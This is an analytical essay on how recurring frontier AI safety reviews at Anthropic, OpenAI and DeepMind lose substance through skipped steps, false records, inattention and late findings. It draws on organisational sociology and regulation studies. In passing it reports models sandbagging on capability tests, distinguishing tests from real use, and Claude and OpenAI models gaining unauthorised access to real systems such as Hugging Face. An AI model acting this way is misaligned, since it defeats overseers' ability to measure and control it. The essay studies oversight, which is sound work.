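# Compliance fatigue and box-ticking in recurring AI safety reviews

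## What recurring AI safety reviews are and how they lose substance

In a recurring AI safety review, a company assesses the dangers of an AI system on a schedule or each time it releases a model. The review can inform decisions about whether to release the model, what protections to put around it, or whether to continue training it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy for such reviews in September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in 2024. These policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Each one sets out which abilities the company tests for and what safeguards those abilities require.

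The reviews are frequent. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, each with a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. During that period it also published a risk report, a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose. Much of this work is the same each time, which raises a familiar worry about box-ticking, where people complete the form of a review without doing the examination it is supposed to involve.

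### One release, step by step

One example is OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra in the summer of 2026. The rules come from the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it later judged Astra by one of the framework's thresholds.

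The review begins with capability tests, which OpenAI runs during development and again before deployment. They cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to speed up AI research itself. Because releases have become frequent, the company relies on tests that it can repeat at scale, and it plans periodic deeper studies to validate them. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to draw it out (a task known as elicitation), or that the model performed below its real level, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to use an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

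Staff then compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two in each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help. No test score is equivalent to either description, so someone has to judge whether a model meets it. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

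The threshold determines how much the safeguards assessment has to show. For a High model, OpenAI needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified what a Critical standard of protection would be. Such protection takes substantial computing power and time. The monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory that August for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, according to Constantin, and the company also paused training for about two weeks.

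The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, then recommends the safeguards that a deployment needs. The company's leadership, which also answers for the product's commercial success, makes the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

The public sees the system card, which reports test results, threshold judgments and safeguards. It may also include an external review, in which people outside the company assess the developer's evidence or conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contributed one to the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1. It worked mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. METR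 drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows much the same order. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels, and the company sets alert thresholds on its early-warning tests to flag a model that may reach such a level before the next round of testing. Under the September 2025 version, a model that has reached a level needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before an external launch.

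Anthropic's thresholds are less closely tied to the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing a collective action problem among developers. Each threshold now corresponds to a set of company plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its page on the policy on 2 December.

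Some of this happens before a public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate protections for the research stage, for use inside the company and for use by customers.

### A risk report and its calendar

A release review covers one model, while a risk report covers everything important that a company is running on a given day. Anthropic has committed to producing a risk report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models.

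The report has a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. It must cover every model that is public on that date, and any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those of every model in earlier reports. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then review the draft and comments, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board, receive the report and the decisions afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

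Anthropic then publishes the report with redactions, and must disclose that it made them, while at least 200 employees get the full text. It must hold a formal external review only if the report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits what an outside researcher would need to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the trust's approval, sends them a nearly unredacted copy within a week of the board getting the report, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. In its next report, Anthropic must describe where its safeguards differed from its last account of them, which gives each cycle a small check on the one before. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, welcomes these reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a gain in transparency but cautions that they still rest largely on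 self-reporting.

Anthropic has been through this cycle twice. It published its first report in February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in May. The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), had a coverage date of 15 July, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It came out on 14 August, the last day the 30-day limit allowed. It is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, builds its case from eight numbered claims and includes Claude's own review of the argument.

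Outside reviews took longer. On 20 October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they describe as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, followed on 5 November. Mythos 5.1 was out by then, and the system card for Mythos 5.2 is dated four days later.

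The two kinds of review can lead to different conclusions about the same threshold. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research. A day later, it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Both statements can be true because one is about a model and the other is about the company. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The risk report schedule does not depend on releases, so under the policy the next report is due by mid-February 2027.

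### What the law requires

Two legal texts now put some of these reviews on a fixed schedule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must review their frontier safety framework at least once a year and publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

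The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories submit a report to the EU's AI Office before they place one of the riskiest models on the market. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and reassess their safety framework at least every twelve months.

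Companies have responded with additional documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with both texts. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. A single model can therefore go through several overlapping reviews, and the legal requirements are much stricter about when a document is due than about how thoroughly anyone must check before signing it.

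### Four ways a review fails

People use "box-ticking" for at least four different things, and the remedies have little in common.

The simplest way a review loses substance is that someone skips a step. Looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its internal report and judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities to be low. A starker case at OpenAI involved a safeguard rather than a test. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

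A review step may also be recorded as done when it was skipped or only partly completed. Sometimes a reviewer signs a file without opening it. Honest people can create the same kind of false record when they trust a system that has stopped working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters against misuse, that Anthropic did not notice at the time. Any assessment from those months that counted the filters as fully working overstated the protection in place. These are failures of fidelity, the degree to which people carry out a procedure as designed rather than just record it as done.

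People can also complete a review in full without paying attention. In a hypothetical case, a member of an advisory group receives the seventh safety file of the year, most of which repeats the sixth. The member turns every page, overlooks the one table that has changed, and approves. Nobody skipped a step, and the signature is truthful. Actual cases are hard to document because the failure leaves no trace in the file, but the load on readers is real. Even thezvi, who writes about such documents at length and was glad to have the August report, found it rough to get through.

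Finally, a careful and correct review can still fail to affect the decision, because it comes too late or because the people who decide are free to ignore it. On 5 November METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The August report was nearly twelve weeks old by the time the public could read this, though METR may have told Anthropic privately before then. External review comes late partly by design, since formal external reviewers receive a risk report after the chief executive has approved it. A late finding can still shape the next report, however, and Anthropic intends to work toward finishing external review before the board's own.

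Only the inattentive review is a case of fatigue. The word covers compliance fatigue, in which people who must prepare or undergo reviews put in less effort over repeated cycles, and reviewer fatigue, in which the people who judge take less care because of long sessions or heavy caseloads. In both, people still do the work, but less well than before. A skipped test may come from a deadline or a missing tool, a false record may come from a wish to look compliant, and alert reviewers may produce a review that has no influence. Tiredness can also lead people to skip steps and sign things they have not read, but an investigator who assumes it is the cause will probably miss the others. Shorter files and rested reviewers would help an inattentive panel, but not one whose advice arrives after the launch.

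Inattention alone does not prove fatigue, because the reviewer may never have read closely. Showing fatigue requires evidence that the same reviewers, or similar ones, did better in an earlier cycle.

Companies and regulators can measure completion most easily, by dividing the number of steps recorded as done by the number due. Suppose a developer has ten releases in a year, and an expert must read a sample of test transcripts for each one. If the expert skips one reading and logs the omission, the completion rate is 90%. The rate is 100% if the expert skips it but ticks the box anyway, or reads all ten samples without paying attention. It is also 100% if the expert reads them very well but the findings reach management a week after each launch. A year with none of these failures gets the same score. The developer that admits its omission gets the lowest score, so a company that rewards a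 high rate encourages goodharting, in which staff satisfy the measure without fulfilling its purpose.

A completion rate also leaves out anything missing from the checklist. In July 2026, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident. The July scan would have counted as complete on a checklist. Anthropic's policy also provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company kept to its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Such a check can catch a skipped step and perhaps a false record, but it is poorly suited to catching inattention or a lack of influence.

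Other evidence can distinguish the cases. A back-check, which is a second, independent inspection of a sample of items already reviewed, can expose records of work that nobody did. A seeded fault, which is a known defect deliberately placed in a review, tests whether reviewers are paying attention. Determining whether a review had any influence requires comparing its findings and their dates with the decision. Sociologists use the term decoupling for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal procedures and what it does, and this can involve any of the four failures.

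### Three older kinds of review

AI companies have barely three years of experience with such reviews. Hospitals, universities and listed companies have much longer records, which researchers have studied in some detail.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which an operating team reads aloud at three points in an operation. Like a release review, it requires busy people who want to proceed to stop and confirm the same things each time. It differs in that a team may use it several times a day, usually learns within weeks how the patient fared, and operates on human bodies, which do not change from one year to the next.

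An institutional review board (IRB), the US committee that must approve research on human subjects, is closer to an AI company's advisory group, because its members judge a written case from people who want to go ahead. IRBs see a steady stream of applications, while an advisory group sees a handful of models, and most of the procedures IRBs judge are familiar. Like AI reviewers, though, they seldom learn whether a decision was right.

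Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX 404) requires a yearly assessment of a company's controls over its financial reporting. As in a risk report with external review, management assesses itself and, at larger companies, an outside auditor checks the result. However, accounting controls change slowly under settled standards, and later corrections to the accounts reveal some of the material weaknesses (flaws in the controls serious enough to let a major misstatement through) that a review missed.

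AI models are by far the least stable of these objects. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. The review criteria change as well. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and at least three of them revised the wording of a capability threshold. A reviewer who assesses something new each time perhaps has less reason to be bored than a nurse filling in a five-hundredth checklist, but also has less chance to learn what a sound result looks like. Feedback is also scarce because the catastrophes that these reviews should prevent are rare, so a review that missed a danger can look the same for years as one that had no danger to find. Findings from the older fields about how people behave when they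 repeat a task are therefore likely to apply to AI better than findings about how well a particular procedure works.

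## The view that organisations review for show

One explanation of box-ticking, from the sociology of organisations, is that a company adopts a review because regulators, investors and the public expect a responsible company to have one. Simply having the review gives the company most of what it wanted. Careful examination would cost more and might turn up something embarrassing, so the people involved gradually settle for completing the form. If this is right, repeated reviews normally become empty, and those that keep changing decisions are the exceptions that need explaining.

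### Procedures that earn trust by existing

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic statement of this view. They proposed that many formal procedures spread because they bring legitimacy. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation looks like, and an organisation that fits the definition gains trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not its procedures improve the work. Most theorists at the time assumed that organisations have departments, policies and rules because these help people coordinate their work. Meyer and Rowan cited research that cast doubt on this assumption by showing that people often broke the rules and failed to carry out decisions, and that inspection was often too vague to control much.

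General rules often fit particular jobs badly. A government-required curriculum, for example, may not suit a school's students. A school that enforced it strictly might teach worse, and one that inspected its own lessons closely would mainly record its failures to comply. The school would also lose legitimacy if it openly rejected the rule or admitted that its procedures do not match its work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually resolve this by decoupling, which means that managers keep the formal structure intact, leave the practical work to professionals, and avoid collecting information that would show how far the two differ. Hospitals, in their account, try to ignore data on cure rates. Inspections become ceremonial and continue because outsiders expect them.

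This can happen without anyone lying. People in a decoupled organisation assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and Meyer and Rowan thought this good faith was genuine. Similarly, a member of an AI company's advisory group might never ask to see a transcript because they trust that the testers tested well.

Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling in organisations whose output is harder for outsiders to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it if it is bad, so a car maker has to keep its procedures fairly close to its work. A high school graduate is much harder to discredit. AI safety reviews are closer to the school, because a review produces a judgment that a model is safe enough, and the disasters that would refute that judgment are rare. Testing has also become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,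 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

Their paper is a theoretical argument illustrated with examples. It gives reasons to expect decoupling in a field like AI safety, but no estimate of how common it is.

### How outsiders come to accept the form

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that outside inspections, the obvious remedy for reviews done for show, tend to end up being done for show too. An auditor cannot recheck everything a large organisation does, so the auditor checks the organisation's system of controls instead. The organisation then has a reason to make that system easy to audit, with tidy records and clear sign-offs, while the underlying work may get little attention from anyone.

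In the United States, federal inspectors review the planning documents and records of pipeline operators' risk-management programmes. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), this is a less direct check on whether operators carry out their plans than looking at an installed safety device would be. British and Norwegian offshore oil regulators go further by sending staff on extended visits to facilities or having them join the operations centres, but this requires staff who know the industry very well.

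Courts can also come to accept formal procedures as compliance. In *Working Law* (2016), the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman brings together her research on how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what they required, so employers wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. Judges increasingly treated the existence of these structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining how well they worked. In effect, employers had helped to define what the law required of them. Something similar could happen with AI if a court judged whether a developer had acted responsibly only by checking that it had a framework and a system card, as other developers do.

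Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how formal reviews came to accept recurring damage to the space shuttle's booster rockets. Before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the rockets' joints. At the reviews before later flights, they explained the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Each time the shuttle returned safely, that judgment became the baseline for the next review, so slightly worse damage could pass as a small departure from normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

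The Challenger case is a rather poor example of reviewing for show, although it is usually grouped with the others. The launch reviews were demanding, and by Vaughan's account the engineers mostly followed the rules and believed in what they were doing. The case does show that repetition can lower a standard even when nobody decides to lower it and nobody is reviewing for show.

### A test from pollution planning

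A law that demands only paperwork would be a good test of the view. If organisations review for show, we would expect them to produce the paperwork and change nothing else.

Management-based regulation comes close to this. It requires each company to study its own risks and set goals and procedures to reduce them, and the regulator leaves the content to the company. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed technical rules, and that much of the EU's AI Act already works this way. Requirements to write and follow a frontier safety framework are similar.

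In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied 14 US states that adopted management-based regulations for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The study used several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants under the rules with changes at plants elsewhere. Bennear looked at the total quantity of toxic chemicals the plants released, their efforts to prevent pollution, and the number of chemicals they reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register. The number reported matters because a plant can look cleaner just by reporting less.

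Plants under the planning rules had larger falls in the total pounds of chemicals released and were more likely to engage in source reduction, which means changing production to create less waste. The laws did not require either, so the requirement to plan seems to have changed how the plants operated. However, the plants themselves supply the figures in the register.

In a related study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) followed nearly 6,500 manufacturing facilities from 1988 to 2003. They estimated that state pollution prevention programmes cut a facility's annual releases by 11% to 15% on average. The programmes included telephone advice, seminars, grants and awards, as well as fees and penalties tied to reporting. The estimate therefore covers a wider and softer set of policies than Bennear's planning rules and should not be read as the effect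 of planning.

Their more revealing result is that facilities responded to fees and penalties by changing their releases, but only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Meyer and Rowan drew a very similar contrast between cars and graduates, but here whether practice changed depended on whether someone could check the result within a single industry, and perhaps within a single factory.

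The National Academies, citing Bennear among others, concluded that the effect of required planning on behaviour may be hard to sustain because the planning becomes "a paperwork exercise" for at least some firms. Some people in the offshore industry call extensive documentation that has little to do with practice "pencil-whipping". The same report cites research by Chinander and colleagues on risk plans for hazardous chemicals, which found that some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold for regulation. Some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the rule had increased the risk at those firms.

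The National Academies also suggest a less cynical reason for the fading. Planning makes managers think about problems they had ignored, and they solve the easy ones first. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of a solvent a year. Its first review finds leaking valves and saves 20 tonnes, its second finds a better cleaning method and saves 8, and its third finds nothing. The third review may have been as careful as the first, and the plant still releases 72 tonnes rather than 100. A later rise back towards 100 would be much better evidence that people had stopped paying attention than a review that found no new savings.

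So a shrinking yield does not prove that a review has become a formality. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to track the level of releases for years and independently check what the later reviews examined. Little research does this. The National Academies found a lack of systematic evidence on which types of safety regulation work and under what conditions.

A factory may use the same solvents for decades, so its safety reviews can find fewer problems over time because the easy ones have already been found. Each new AI model, however, brings abilities and failures that earlier reviews could not have covered. If an AI company's reviews found less and less while its models became more capable, inattention would be a more plausible explanation than it is for a factory.

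### What outsiders can see of AI reviews

AI safety frameworks have spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most AI safety commitments are still voluntary. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper while differing in practice. Outsiders can compare AI companies' published frameworks in some detail, but they mostly can't compare what the companies do in practice.

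The most thorough attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is responsible for this work. Each criterion is scored from 0% to 100%, and a company that writes "we may consider" an action gets less credit than one that writes "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

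The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing provision from any framework for each criterion. The benchmark is deliberately high, though, and comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

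Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these grades cannot show how carefully a company carries out its reviews. A company with strong internal practices but a thin document will score too low, and one that makes detailed promises and ignores them will score too high. They cite xAI as an example of poor follow-through, because it released its model Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Even in judging the documents, the method rewards a company for having a threshold and does not penalise it for setting one that no model will soon reach.

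The choice of evidence can change the ranking considerably. Meta scored 21% in this assessment and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm might occur and about monitoring after release. AI Lab Watch, whose ratings cover more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company could improve its grade in an assessment of frameworks by writing its framework more clearly, without changing its practices. Meyer and Rowan would expect this kind of improvement, though it may still be worth making because a clear promise is easier to hold a company to.

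The ratings also bear on the drift that Vaughan described, because people need a fixed point of comparison to notice a standard slipping. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it is willing to accept, and several measure their risks relative to those of competitors. Under a relative standard, all of them could become more dangerous together while each company's reviewers kept finding no significant increase. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The company left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August 2025.

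### One policy for the company and another for the state

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a document written with the law in mind alongside their voluntary policy. Anthropic's, the Frontier Compliance Framework, dates from December 2025. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than the compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive.

A sceptic would see a pure case of decoupling here. The company gives the state a document that meets the statute, but makes its important decisions under another document that it can rewrite when it likes. The law may even encourage this. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore want the company to promise as little in the enforceable document as the statute permits. If regulators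 then treated that document as the measure of responsible conduct, the result would closely resemble what Edelman found among employers.

A company may also have an innocent reason to keep two documents. It may want to promise more than the law requires, and may be more willing to do so if missing those extra goals does not lead to a fine. With only one document, it might delete them. Since either explanation could account for the two documents, having them is weak evidence of a company's motives. Better evidence would be whether the same staff and tests serve both documents, and whether the company updates its compliance framework when its practice changes, but outsiders mostly cannot find this out.

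### Replies to the view

The best reply to Meyer and Rowan is that a company has to hire someone who knows about safety to run a safety review, even one set up purely for appearances. That person has a title, access to information and a reason to object, and usually cares what other specialists think. Over the years, such people can come to enforce a rule that executives meant only for show. Meyer and Rowan partly allowed for this, since they thought that people who uphold an organisation's public face also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage."

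A review done for show can still expose real problems. In one small example, Anthropic noticed that transcripts were missing from an earlier scan while it was preparing material for METR. Even if it had invited METR only to impress outsiders, someone would still have had to gather the files and would have found the gap.

This reply works only where the staff have some standing. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer's in detail, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Coglianese and Crum are optimistic about management-based rules for AI, but they also warn that without continuing outside oversight, companies may "go through the motions", and conclude that some form of auditing is necessary.

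A more basic objection is that the view can explain anything a company does. On this view, a company that skips a test has procedures decoupled from its work, one that runs the test is performing a ceremony, and one that delays a launch because of the result is making an expensive gesture to reassure regulators. Someone who reasons like this has stopped learning from evidence and has no advice for a company that wants to improve.

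The view that organisations review for show is useful only if it rules something out in advance. Its strong form should rule out a review that stops a valuable product over a problem that outsiders did not know about and were unlikely to discover. A developer that cancelled a release because of its own findings would be a serious counterexample, particularly if it gained little publicity. Bennear's study already counts against the strong form, because plants that had to write plans also released less pollution.

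The evidence better fits a weaker version of this view, that organisations keep a review substantive where outsiders can check the result and let it become a formality where they cannot. Bui and Kapon's finding on easily monitored chemicals supports this. So does evidence from hospitals, where observers in the operating theatre have caught staff recording checklist steps that nobody carried out, which the paper record alone would not have revealed.

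The weaker version can be tested for AI. It predicts that reviews will be most careful about things anyone can try on a public model, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request, and least careful about models that only the developer's own staff can use. OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face fits this pattern, but it is one case, and it could be explained just as well by OpenAI having honestly underestimated the model. A fair test would compare how thoroughly the same developer reviews its public and internal models, which would require access to both sets of records.

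## The view that too much review is the cause

Another explanation is that safety reviewers are mostly sincere, but start ticking boxes when a rule requires a lot of work and does little for safety. Someone who suspects a company of reviewing for show would usually want stricter rules and more checks, but these would make box-ticking worse if the rules are causing it.

Holden Karnofsky set out the fullest version of this argument in an essay published in February 2026, the same day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky led the development of that version, according to GovAI, and had worked with METR in 2023 to devise the basic idea behind such policies. Few people have worked so closely on one. But he was also defending his own work, and he has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, as critics pointed out. His evidence is mostly his own experience,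 and he gives no figures for how much staff time the old rules took.

### How a costly rule turns into a formality

Karnofsky judges a safety rule by how much risk it removes relative to the trouble it causes the business. A rule with a bad ratio uses up the time and energy of the employees who care most about catastrophic risk, because they also do much of the work that a safety policy creates. It encourages goodharting, since staff who think a rule is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording. It also causes resentment, which can spread from the rule to the whole policy and then to safety work in general.

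Suppose a policy requires a specialist to spend 40 hours on a biology test at each release, and every recent model has scored close to full marks. Over ten releases, the company spends 400 expert hours on results that everyone could have predicted. A specialist who starts copying the last write-up is using the time fairly sensibly, but risks carrying the habit over to a test that does matter.

This account explains how capable people who believe in safety could end up completing reviews without much thought. A wish to look responsible does not easily explain this on its own.

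### Three cases at Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined.

Karnofsky's best example of a rule that worked is the ASL-3 requirement that Anthropic make it hard to jailbreak its models, or trick them into ignoring their restrictions, to get help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky believes they prioritized this work largely because of the policy, and Anthropic also lists the classifiers among the policy's successes.

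Much of the benefit was in coordination. Departments with other priorities had to fit the classifiers into the products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get outside platforms that offer Claude to run the classifiers too. A public goal with the leadership's support gave these departments a reason to cooperate. Anthropic also wrote a report on these safeguards in May 2025. When someone later proposed changing a classifier or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the decision in the report's next update, so the recurring review influenced decisions even between reviews.

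Karnofsky calls this a partial success and is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, which Anthropic disclosed that August. The policy could mobilise the whole company, but it had not prevented this gap.

The results for information security were mixed. The ASL-3 security standard pushed Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which Karnofsky counts as a gain. But much of the effort went into protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's network. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

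Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required that even a skilled employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, which Anthropic could probably have met without the network limits. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the main biological danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it came into force.

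Karnofsky's example of a harmful requirement is preparing for ASL-4 and ASL-5. Staff generally understood these levels to require Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection by then without stopping development, potentially for years. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

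A target this far off did not make anyone work faster. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope the threshold would come late. Karnofsky compares this to a runner, who will run five kilometres faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

These cases don't quite fit the claim that companies review too much. The jailbreak defences took a great deal of work and went best, so the amount of work can't be what matters most. All three cases are also about safeguards rather than reviews. They relate to reviews because a safeguard that a company can't achieve puts pressure on the people who decide whether a model needs it.

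### Findings that cost too much

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop or drastically slow its work if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

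The pressure matters because the evidence rarely settles how risky a model is. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either, a situation Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

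Suppose that reviewers in this position think a model is about as likely as not to have crossed a threshold. If crossing it means another month of work on filters, they can easily assume that it has. If it means a two-year halt, they will probably recheck every worrying result, and perhaps the definition of the threshold. Questioning unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones is enough to make the review go wrong, even if nobody falsifies anything.

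Anthropic's record is consistent with this. In May 2025 it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which it was able to implement, as a precaution. In November 2026, nine months after it dropped the general promise to pause, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That threshold descends from the old policy's highest one, and a company that had to stop work after such an announcement might have found reasons to delay it. But Anthropic's models had also become much more capable by then, so the announcement does not prove that lower stakes made the company more candid.

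### What Anthropic found in October 2024

The best evidence on the burden of reviewing itself dates from October 2024, when Anthropic looked back on its first year under its policy and identified four ways it had not fully met the policy's requirements.

The original policy required evaluations every three months, and the latest round was three days late. Anthropic said the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, but some evaluations still lacked the basic techniques. It had also replaced a set of placeholder tasks with tasks it considered better, although the policy arguably required it to amend the text first. The policy also called for a safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this margin because it could not make such predictions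 confidently with its techniques.

Version 2.0 of the policy, released at the same time, lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Version 2.0 also dropped some detailed instructions, such as using 1% of a model's computing power for elicitation, because specific methods could become outdated.

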